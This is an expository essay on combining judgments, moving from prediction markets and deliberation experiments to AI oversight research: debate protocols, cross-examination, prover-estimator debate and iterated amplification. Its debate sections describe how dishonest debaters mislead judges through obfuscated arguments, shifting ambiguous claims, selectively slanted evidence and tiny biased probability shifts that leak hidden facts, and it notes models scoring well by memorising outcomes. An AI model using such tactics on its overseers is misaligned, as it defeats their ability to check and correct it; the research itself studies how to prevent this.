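The project also ran prediction markets. Tetlock explains in Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* that, in theory, markets should "always win" because they combine a crowd's knowledge most efficiently. The alternative is a prediction poll, in which people state their probabilities and receive Brier scores, and a statistician combines the answers.

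*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes a randomized comparison of prediction markets and polls, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the polls beat the markets when the researchers combined team forecasts by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result to correct for consistent over- or underconfidence. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, when a trader might have to wait months to profit from being right.

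The weighting explicitly gives less influence to people who have often been wrong, as a market does by reducing their wealth. But these forecasters lose no money, and they have no reason to hide what they know from a teammate. The winning method therefore kept the selection that competition provides while removing much of the rivalry. It still needed scored questions to set the weights, so it is also limited by the shortage of checked answers.

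Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that forecasts combining market prices with people's stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone. This is another sign that people have useful knowledge that their trades don't fully convey.

The 2017 comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Atanasov and colleagues then used data from the fourth season to compare small elite crowds with ordinary ones in both markets and team polls. Their markets used an automated trader that always offers a price, because ordinary auctions work poorly with few traders. In a separate randomized test with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, this design beat an ordinary auction, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

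The elite crowds were more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size. That difference was much larger than any difference between markets and polls, which were statistically tied. So choosing the right people mattered more than choosing between the two systems. This favors selection, but it doesn't show that the selected people have to keep competing afterwards.

Markets and polls were also equally good at identifying the best forecasters. When the researchers moved the top traders into polls, the traders did as well as people who had qualified through polls. Below the top 2%, though, market earnings were a less reliable guide from one season to the next than Brier scores. A trader can make most of a season's profit on one large bet, but a single question can have only a small effect on a forecaster's Brier score.

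### When listening costs two dollars

The volunteers in these teams had chosen to spend hours on forecasting and could talk whenever they liked. Most people who might deliberate have other demands on their time. In *When Does Deliberating Improve Decisionmaking?* (2006), the political scientist Mathew McCubbins and the law professor Daniel Rodriguez tested what happens when talking and listening have a price. Groups of 4 to 15 university students solved multiple-choice mathematics problems, each with two possible answers and a 60-second limit. A student gained $1 for a correct answer, lost $1 for a wrong one and could leave the problem blank. If every member answered correctly, each also received $10.

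The students sat behind partitions and stayed anonymous. Before answering, they could recommend one of the two answers to the rest of the group, and could see a tally of the recommendations. Everybody had the same interest in finding the right answer, so nobody had a reason to mislead the others. The researchers varied only whether sending a recommendation or seeing the tally cost $2.

| Condition | Average earnings per student per problem |
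|---|---|
| No communication | $1.42 |
| Speaking and listening free | $5.53 |
| $2 to speak, listening free | $3.22 |
| Speaking free, $2 to listen | $1.09 |
| $2 to speak and $2 to listen | $0.33 |

Free communication nearly quadrupled what students earned. Charging for speech reduced that gain, charging for listening eliminated it, and charging for both left students worse off than with no communication. The effect of charging both fees varied with group size. Groups of four earned $1.79, not significantly different from the $1.36 they earned without communication, but earnings fell from $2.07 to $0.92 in groups of eight and from $1.21 to a loss of $0.17 in groups of fifteen.

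To see why the fee does so much damage, consider a student who has no idea which answer is right. If she guesses, she is as likely to lose a dollar as to gain one, so she earns nothing on average. A reliable tally would earn her $1 for certain, which doesn't cover the $2 fee, so the rest has to come from the $10 bonus. The tally raises her chance of being right from a half to one, but she gets the bonus only if everybody else is right as well. If the probability of that is $P$, the tally is worth $1 + 5P$ dollars to her, and she should pay only if $P$ is greater than 1/5. $P$ is 1/8 when the other three members of a group of four are guessing, and about 1 in 16,000 when fourteen others are guessing.

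McCubbins and Rodriguez conclude that refusing to listen is the best choice whatever the others do. That seems too strong, because a student who is confident that the others will listen and answer correctly should put $P$ near 1, which makes the tally worth almost $6. If everybody had paid both fees and answered correctly, each would have earned $7 a problem, about five times what they earned alone. The group would have gained from deliberating, but no student could be sure that the others would pay for it. Some still paid to speak, presumably to people who weren't listening, and those fees help explain why the last condition was worse than silence.

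The experiment also put deliberation at a disadvantage in other ways. Students received a tally of recommendations, which gave them much less information than the arguments forecasters exchanged on their website. Because students were anonymous, they couldn't learn who was good at mathematics, and one wrong answer lost everybody the bonus. McCubbins and Rodriguez answered some of these objections. When they lowered the fee to $1, most students still refused to pay it. In preliminary trials, they let students attach a short proof to each recommendation, with proofs of wrong answers containing a flaw, but students were no more willing to pay to listen. They also argue that real political questions are harder, since these often have no verifiable answer and people's interests conflict.

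But the students' results don't contradict those of the Good Judgment Project, since discussion improved judgment in both when it was free or people were willing to spend time on it. The students' results also suggest that people may stop listening even when listening would benefit the group, because each person bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. A committee of ten software reviewers has this problem, since each member may reasonably hope that another has read a given page, but a manager reviewing alone doesn't, because she receives most of the benefit of her own attention.

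McCubbins and Rodriguez prefer what they call expertise systems, in which people know who is informed and have a reason to trust them. They cite experiments by Cheryl Boudreau in which one student learned the right answer to a problem and then made a statement to the others. Earnings were 223% higher than among students working alone if the speaker shared the listeners' interests, and 200% higher if the speaker faced a $15 penalty for lying or was certain to have the statement verified. The penalty and verification results are useful where a listener can't assume shared interests, as with an AI model that may have learned to please its users. But verification was easy in these experiments because the experimenters already knew the answers. McCubbins and Rodriguez doubted that setting experts against each other would help jurors learn if the jurors had no other reason to trust them.

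### Voters who have little time

Most voters know little about the details of the complicated policies they judge in elections. Advocates of deliberation often propose that voters learn and talk more. Shapiro, who defends party competition, thinks their concern about voters' ignorance is misplaced. Following the economist Anthony Downs, he suggests that this ignorance may be a sensible way to budget scarce time. He would rather make politicians argue in public about the programs they intend to carry out.

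Shapiro distinguishes argument from deliberation. People who argue expect somebody to win, and a claim stands until somebody defeats it with a better one, whereas people who deliberate look for agreement. He thinks the two need different institutions. Argument works best with two strong parties, one governing while the other attacks its policies and waits to replace it. A voter then needs to know roughly what the government promised, what it did and what the opposition offers instead. In a coalition, the parties settle the program after the election and can blame each other when it fails. Shapiro's example is the automatic spending cuts that the US Congress approved in 2011, which were supposed to be so unpleasant to both parties that they would compromise to avoid them. They didn't compromise, and each side blamed the other when the cuts took effect.

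Deliberation can also give power to whoever has the most time. A jury that must be unanimous may examine the evidence thoroughly, but jurors who want to go home may also give in to a stubborn member who can stay longer. They then appear to agree, though nobody has changed their mind about the evidence. Shapiro thinks no rule can make people deliberate in good faith when power is at stake. He observes that the British House of Lords deliberated best after 1911, when it had lost most of its power.

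Shapiro's case is mainly about holding governments accountable and preventing people with money or intense preferences from capturing them, and time is a small part of it. He also says that democracy exists to manage power relations, not to maximize overall welfare. So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that party competition finds the truth. Two parties can share the same mistake, and neither gains by exposing it if voters like the mistake. Voters who are short of time are also easy to mislead with a confident answer, because they have to check it themselves.

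A deliberative democrat can reply that competition and deliberation can be combined. The law professor Bruce Ackerman and the political scientist James Fishkin have proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which citizens would watch a televised debate between the main candidates in groups of 15. Each group would choose a foreman and draw up questions, which local party representatives would answer in the afternoon before an audience of about 500. The parties would still compete and would not have to agree on anything, but the people judging them would have spent a day preparing, which would address voters' ignorance.

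McCubbins and Rodriguez reply that such a plan is really an expertise system, since citizens would mostly be learning from candidates, foremen and moderators. They accept that days of intense preparation may teach people enough about one subject, but doubt that citizens would do it repeatedly. A small random sample of citizens could do the work for everyone else, as a jury does, which would take far less time in total. Shapiro objects that if such a body only advises, it's unclear why anyone should listen to it, and if it decides, people will try to capture it. The forecasting results suggest one reason to listen to an advisory body, which is a public record on questions with known answers. Superforecasters had such a record, but a citizens' panel that recommends a tax policy doesn't, and may never acquire one.

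### Resolved forecasts as a training signal

Developers can also train an AI model on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. They ask the model for a probability, look up what happened and use the negative Brier score as the reward. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, so this reward favors calibration, unlike a reward based only on whether the answer was right. No human has to judge the model's reasoning, so the model can't raise its reward by flattering a judge.

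Human time is much less of a limit when the forecaster is a model. A volunteer answered about 50 questions in a year, while a developer can run a model on thousands in a day. Checked answers are still scarce, and the developer has to choose them carefully. If the model's training text includes reports of an event, the model can score well by reproducing the outcome, without learning anything about forecasting. The developer therefore has to use events that happened after that text ends and keep later news out of anything the model is given while answering.

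Surprises like the stabbing in December 2011 also affect the reward. A model that sensibly gave such an event a 5% chance would score very badly when it happened, and training on that one question would push it towards predicting more stabbings. These effects roughly cancel out over many unrelated questions, but not when a hundred questions all depend on the same election or financial crisis. More computing power can't speed up the arrival of new, unrelated events to train on.

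## The debate game, which cuts the human's work to a few checks

Developers can train a model on old forecasting questions because the outcomes are known. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a thirty-page analysis of payment software is sound.

Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "favor the model that said the most useful true thing." Each model tries to maximize its chance of winning, which it can raise only by lowering the other's. The two can be copies of one model playing against itself, as Go programs do in training. This keeps them evenly matched, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute, as a much stronger debater might.

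The models' answers usually conflict, but they don't have to. Each model chooses what to argue for, so neither has to lie. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one debater a false answer to see whether the honest debater wins.

Debate is mainly a way of training models. Once a model has learned which answers it can defend, people can ask it a question and take its answer without running a debate, so the manager might never watch one.

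Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two AI debaters, who share the names Alice and Bob with Christiano's human rivals. A person asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she loses. The traveller only has to follow four short statements, not compare every destination in the world. Alice also loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Over many games, she learns to open with Hawaii.

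The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, and it could be true for some subjects and not others. One reason to believe it is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. But the judge has to accept that one flaw is enough, which people may find unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still side with Bob because the moving one went unanswered. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a lie the judge believed before the debate may be very hard to refute.

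### Why a limited judge can settle very hard questions

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer. They usually treat polynomial growth, where the work grows as a fixed power of the length, as manageable. Working alone, the judge can settle only questions that take a manageable amount of work. If a model proposes an answer and she checks it, she can settle more, just as she could check a huge jigsaw puzzle more easily than solve it. If a second model can then attack the proposal, she can settle still more.

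With one statement from each side, the correct answer is "yes" when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Here $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice has some statement $x$ that the judge will accept whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns.

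Counting prime numbers shows how debate reduces the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, which is one too many. The judge can't count them herself, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635. Alice must misstate at least one of them to reach her total, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way, and after twenty divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each step and test whether that last number is prime. If they were counting primes of up to 300 digits, no computer could examine all the candidates one by one, but the debate would need only about 1,000 divisions. If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully every time and Bob can't win.

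The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have all the computing power they need, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Bob, for instance, has to know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem still shows that a judge's limited ability need not by itself limit what she can supervise.

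Even in theory, the method has trouble with questions that involve chance. Suppose Alice has to simulate a typical year of sales for a shop. She can make every day slightly lucky, so that each day looks plausible but the yearly total is absurd. Checking one day would not expose her. Irving and colleagues leave open how to design a natural debate for such questions.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random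 pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images.

The results depended on making the liar commit to one false digit. When the liar could switch digits during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rules also prevented either debater from faking a pixel. A model arguing in words about payment software can invent evidence unless the judge can look at the code.

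### Counting what the judge reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge must read by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits she must inspect to reach the correct verdict no matter how the dishonest debater plays. A bit is a single 0 or 1 from either the question or the transcript. The debaters can write as much as they like without affecting the count.

The main technique is cross-examination. A long calculation can be broken into tiny steps called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and the last output is her answer. Bob then picks one gate and claims that its output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up that gate's output and two inputs and checks them against the gate's rule. If Bob is right, he wins, and otherwise Alice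 does.

One check is enough because, if Alice's final output is false, her record must depart from the true calculation at some first gate. The inputs to that gate are correct but its output is wrong, so it breaks the rule and Bob can point to it. If Alice has made no errors, any gate Bob chooses will pass.

For a calculation with $s$ gates, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. With a million gates, $\log_2 s$ is about 20, so she reads about 23 bits. Twenty of them tell her which gate Bob means, and the other three are the output and inputs she checks. A billion gates would require only 33.

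This requires Alice to write a very long record. In another method, the debaters trace a single path from the final answer back to the question, choosing one input at each gate. The transcript is much shorter, but the judge has to read all of it plus one bit of the question. If the million gates formed a thousand layers, the judge would read about 1,001 bits instead of 23.

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would normally have to study a long debate, Alice can write out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These questions are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each question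 length.

The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. If she reads $\ell$ bits one at a time, her verdict can depend on at most $2^\ell$ positions, so she must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits when all $n$ bits of a question matter, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Choosing at random what to read would save about three bits at most. Proving that some ordinary problem needs many more bits would also be very hard. A proof that one needs $\log_2 n+6$ bits would show that it needs circuits with at least $8n$ gates, and the best such proof so far reaches about $5n$.

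But the number of bits is a poor guide to how long the human's work takes. A person can use the twenty bits of location almost instantly, by turning to page 19, and then spends the time checking the step. In the theorem that step is as simple as possible, but the manager would have to decide whether two requests can arrive at the same moment, which might take all ten of her minutes or be too hard for her. The debaters could break the question into steps that she can follow, but somebody would have to write those steps out, and the measure doesn't count that work.

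Because the result depends on a single check, the judge's worst mistakes also matter more than her average ones. Suppose she wrongly rejects one valid step in a thousand, and always the same kinds of step. If the step she checked were chosen at random, she would be right 99.9% of the time. But a dishonest Bob who knows her habits will look for a step she would wrongly reject, and a correct analysis of a thousand steps has about a 63% chance of containing one.

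### When neither debater can find the error

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play both debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater understood the puzzle and argued honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

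Its early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater made a few short claims, the next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and the judge ended up deciding a very narrow question.

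Dishonest debaters then made ambiguous claims and later interpreted them however suited them. So the team let debaters question copies of their opponents from earlier in the debate, who wouldn't know which point had since become important, and quote any contradictions to the judge. People can't copy themselves, so the team approximated this, for example by having two people on each side. The team also called this cross-examination, but used it to establish what a claim meant, whereas in the later method Bob only points to a faulty step.

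The new rules left a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. These are long arguments containing an error that neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate. The dishonest debater needn't know where it is either. To build one, she chooses a subclaim that would support her false answer and is about as likely to be true as false. Her opponent knows that either the subclaim is wrong or it doesn't support the answer, but he can't tell which. If she divides each part again in the same way, after ten rounds the error could be in any of about a thousand places, almost all of which are fine.

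Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is an enormous number whose smaller prime factors are extremely difficult to find. An honest debater can show that these factors exist by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some number $X$, and none above $X$ either. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to find the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error, without identifying it.

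Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because a flaw in the proof should be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had been studying. They found no easy way to distinguish these from honest arguments, which were also long and could also fail because of one mistake. Random checks help very little. If an argument has a thousand steps and one error, a judge who checks twenty steps has a 2% chance of finding it.

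Cross-examination took so little work because Bob needed only twenty bits to say where the error was, and now he doesn't know where it is. A rival model that has seen thousands of payment systems might be confident that this one will charge somebody twice but unable to identify which page is wrong. If the manager lets an unrefuted argument stand, she will approve the software. If she accepts the rival's objection without a specific page, a dishonest rival can use the same tactic to block any sound analysis.

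The evidence comes from a small team that ran most of its debates internally, on a few carefully chosen puzzles. The team wanted a method that almost always worked, so its failures don't show that debate is useless to a judge who needs only a modest improvement. It was also less clear how much obfuscation helped dishonest debaters in free-form debates, because they had many other tactics. Still, the problem isn't limited to the puzzles, because people and models learn many things from experience without knowing a step-by-step argument for them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training or could survive a few errors.

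### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

If Bob had unlimited computing power, he could search every step and find the error. Later work tries to guarantee that the honest debater wins without unlimited computing power. *Doubly-efficient* debate limits the effort of the debaters as well as the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explains that the debater defending the correct answer still has the higher expected reward when its computing time is limited.

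Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version for questions that involve uncertain human judgments. Alice works through the calculation and reports the probability of a particular result at each step. Bob can stop her when he thinks a report is inaccurate, and the judge then collects samples of human judgment about that step alone. The guarantee requires that small errors in the probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer, and a number $K$ measures how large that effect can be.

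The number of samples depends on $K$ and not on the length of the calculation, so the method is efficient in theory, but it could still require an impossible amount of human time. For $K=1$, the formula in the protocol gives roughly 20 million samples. A proof can use far more samples than a practical system would need, and a single human check would be enough if people always gave the same answer to a question.

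Alice also has to write out the entire calculation in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. A natural solution is to break the problem into parts and expand only a few of them, but this lets Alice hide an error among the parts, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

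*Prover-estimator* debate, proposed in 2025, addresses this by not requiring Bob to find the error. Alice divides a claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain that the method works when small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so dishonesty can still succeed on a small fraction of them. The guarantee is also weaker because, although Bob can beat any dishonest strategy Alice adopts, the strategy he needs may depend on hers in a complicated way, which makes it harder to learn.

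Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a false entry at least a quarter of the time, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he does, Alice loses immediately.

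In general, if Bob chooses parts in the best random proportions, his chance of picking a false one is at least $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers, $\rho$ is about 4. Alice then divides the part Bob picked, and they repeat this for $d$ levels until a person checks one small claim. Bob has to pick a false part at every level to expose Alice, so a single run exposes her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. The table assumes that each claim has 99 parts and that $\rho$ is 4.

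| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Lowest chance that one run exposes a false answer | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 4 | about 96 million | 1 in 256 | 766 |

This is far better than checking everything, but every run ends with a human check. If each check took a minute, three levels would take more than three hours. In ten minutes, the manager would have about a 94% chance of exposing a false answer with one level, but only about 15% with three. Developers might need only one run per question during training, because even a 1-in-64 risk of exposure makes lying slightly less rewarding. But the judge's mistakes could easily erase honesty's small advantage.

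The protocol also rejects arguments in which everything has to be right. If the payment analysis depends on all thirty pages, its sensitivity is 30, and with a limit of 4 Alice would lose even if every page were correct. She would need a less sensitive argument, perhaps based on many independent simulations, but those could only show that a double charge was unlikely. Li and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that are very sensitive and depend on fuzzy human judgment at every step. This seems reasonable for social science. Proofs and software often can't avoid such sensitivity, but a computer may be able to check their steps without human judgment.

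In return, the new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every individual question in the class, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. But an honest Alice must be able to find a suitable way to divide the problem and answer the parts. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol can't use substantially fewer than about $\rho^d$ checks if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them. To do better, researchers would have to use something about the structure of human judgment, which nobody can read the way they can read a program's code.

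### Correct verdicts and slanted evidence

Even when honesty wins, the debaters can choose which true things to mention. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is unsafe, and Alice wins by showing this honestly. But she selects evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate isn't about the cause. Bob has little reason to object, since correcting that impression wouldn't change the verdict.

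In the mathematical version, Alice slightly raises or lowers every probability she reports, depending on a hidden fact. If each shift is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes, but the shifts gradually reveal the fact to anyone who reads the transcript. For $K=1$, each shift has to be smaller than about 0.04 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees substantial disclosure only over millions of steps. The result measures what the transcript reveals, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the pattern or change her mind because of it. Ordinary arguments give a debater much more room to select what to say, and there too, a reward for the right verdict doesn't control what else the judge comes to believe.

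Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way, even when no single report is bad enough to lose the debate. This would catch the strategy they study, but the judge would have to examine many steps instead of one.

### From winning debates to being honest

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and others sketched one based on debate. Holland and colleagues note that it connects success in debate to honesty but needs further assumptions about training and deployment.

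The training assumptions are necessary because the theorems describe perfect play, which training can at best come close to. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't deliberately mislead anyone, though they admit this is far from a solid argument. They also describe how training could go in circles, with both debaters learning to be honest, then forgetting how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying and wins for a while. Keeping older versions of the model as opponents sometimes prevents this.

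Rewarding only wins and losses may also encourage desperate arguments. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because the size of a loss doesn't matter. A debater who expects to lose may likewise try a misleading claim. The judge could discourage this by giving graded scores, but then each verdict would require more from her.

The theorems also assume that the judge's standards are known, while a model in training has to infer them from her verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that each wrong verdict can then lead to many mistakes by the model. On some problems, the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is correct, but $k$ wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. If $d$ is 10 and the judge is wrong 20 times, that is on the order of 200 mistakes.

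Deployment requires a different assumption, that a model that learned to be honest because a rival could expose it will stay honest when it answers the manager alone. The theorems about debate can't show that it will, and Christiano and Dai couldn't settle the same question about people. Running a debate on some of the manager's real questions would restore some of the risk of exposure, but would also use some of the human time that training was supposed to save.

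## Iterated amplification, which builds a deliberator from short human judgments

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year as debate, trains a model to answer alone as well as a person can with help from copies of the model. Repeating this cycle should produce a model that answers as if a great many people had worked on the question together, each for no more than a few minutes at a time. Unlike debate, the method does not rely on a rival that gains by finding mistakes.

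Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that are too large for one person to do or even to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's opinions about the designs may be too poor to imitate, and results from real transit systems take ten years to arrive. But a person can still see that the choice depends on usefulness, cost and risk, and can decide how much each should count. Amplification tries to build a good answer from these smaller judgments. Go programs also improve by imitating a stronger version of themselves that searches many moves ahead, but the rules of Go determine who won. In amplification, the only standard is the one people apply when they split a question and combine the answers.

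### One question through two levels

Suppose people have ten minutes for each question, and can either answer it directly or split it into parts and combine the answers. The first question is whether a company's payment software could ever charge a customer twice. The person who receives it asks what can start a charge, whether the software could carry out the same charge twice, and whether anything later cancels a duplicate. The second question is still too hard to answer in ten minutes, so another person splits it, asking which function receives a request, what it checks before charging, and whether two requests could both pass the check before the software records either. Someone reads that function and finds that two requests could both pass. This answer goes back up through both levels, and the first person concludes that a double charge is possible unless something later cancels it.

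If the other two parts also split into three, people have to answer 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 questions, which takes them 130 minutes. Training is supposed to remove most of this work, starting with the simplest questions. At first the model answers at random, so people can deal only with questions they can answer without its help. The model learns to copy those answers. The next time someone asks whether a charge could happen twice, the model supplies the three narrow answers, the person combines them, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. After that, it can answer all three parts of the original question.

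Each person does no more work than before, but the answers they combine are built from more and more earlier work. If every split produces three parts, a model that has learned ten levels of splitting would be imitating 88,573 ten-minute steps, or more than seven years of full-time work.

Christiano and colleagues save more human time by training a second model, the human predictor, to imitate how people split questions and combine answers. People answer a sample of questions with the main model's help, and the predictor learns from a record of every choice they make. The predictor then works with copies of the main model to produce many more questions and answers, and the main model learns from these. People must keep answering questions because the predictor has to learn how they react to the main model's answers, which change as that model improves.

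| Who does the work on the payment question | Human minutes |
|---|---|
| People deal with all 13 questions | 130 |
| A person splits and combines, and the trained model answers the three parts | 10 |
| The predictor also does the splitting and combining | 0 |

These figures exclude the human time spent on training. In the 2018 experiments, the predictor needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, depending on the task. If each example had taken a person ten minutes, 24,000 would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Models that learned the same tasks from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. At ten minutes each, ten million examples would take more than 800 working years.

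*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, helped by the model, also inspects the model whenever training changes it. This requires some additional human time, which people spend looking for problems in the model instead of answering questions.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational tasks. In one, the model received a list giving the next item after each of 64 items and had to find the item reached from a starting point after a certain number of steps. A question about 40 steps splits into two about 20 steps, the second starting where the first ends. In another task, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network. Only answers to the most basic questions, such as which item comes next, were guaranteed to be correct.

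The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with training on correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. This shows that the cycle can work without an outside measure of success. It could easily have failed, because a model that learns from its own earlier answers might just reinforce its mistakes.

Mistakes accumulated slightly. The model was always a little less accurate than the combination of model and predictor it was imitating. On questions needing one more split, that combination was in turn a little less accurate than the model was on the shorter questions, because several short answers had to be right at once. Some splitting rules included ways to catch errors. The rule for finding the next point on a route compared the model's suggestion with a random alternative and kept whichever the model judged closer to the destination. If the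 answers to the parts didn't fit together, the rule could return a question mark instead of a guess.

But the "human" was a program that already knew how to split each task correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said they expected later versions to include feedback from actual people. The research group EleutherAI later found that OpenAI's GPT-3, which was very bad at arithmetic, improved greatly when they broke the calculations into steps, but arithmetic is also a task with a well-known correct way to split the work. Today's models are far more capable than any of these, so the results are a poor guide to how well amplification would work now.

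The finished model also doesn't keep the tree of questions. It answers at once, which makes it faster, and may have learned a completely different method from the one people used to train it. It may also detect things that no sequence of small steps would reveal. But the manager receives one answer instead of thirteen short steps she could inspect.

### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes an imaginary limit of this process. A man called Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

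*Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a research organization that has studied how to break thinking into small tasks, gives a more concrete version. It imagines somebody who has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also experiences 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer appears immediately. If each of the 100 copies delegates to 100 more, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, and the person at the top still spends 15 minutes.

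If training worked perfectly, the model would answer roughly as HCH would. So if HCH would give bad answers, better training won't help. This means we can test the idea by studying HCH, without worrying about training.

This is an unusual kind of deliberation because each copy in Ought's tree has at most 15 minutes. In his essay on deliberation and competition, Christiano imagines people changing their minds over ten years or more. Ought's example of a question that one person can't answer in 15 minutes is about supersymmetry, an unfamiliar part of physics, and no copy can spend a month learning physics. A thousand copies could each look up one definition, but somebody who doesn't know the subject has to decide which definitions to ask for and how they fit together.

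One commenter on Christiano's post objected that many different machines, some of them weird, might fit the definition of HCH. For example, if Hugh always passes on the machine's warnings, a machine that attaches the same baseless warning to every answer would fit the definition as well as one that never does. Building the tree from the bottom, starting with copies of Hugh who have no machine, would prevent this because some copy would have to think of the warning first, but it wouldn't stop a bad idea that a copy did think of.

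### People who see only part of the work

HCH can answer hard questions well only if the questions split into short pieces, people in a hurry are reliable on each piece, and small errors don't ruin the result. Ought ran experiments with human volunteers that are relevant to all three conditions.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a problem before passing the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen it. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, solo players could have finished 32 problems in those 48 hours.

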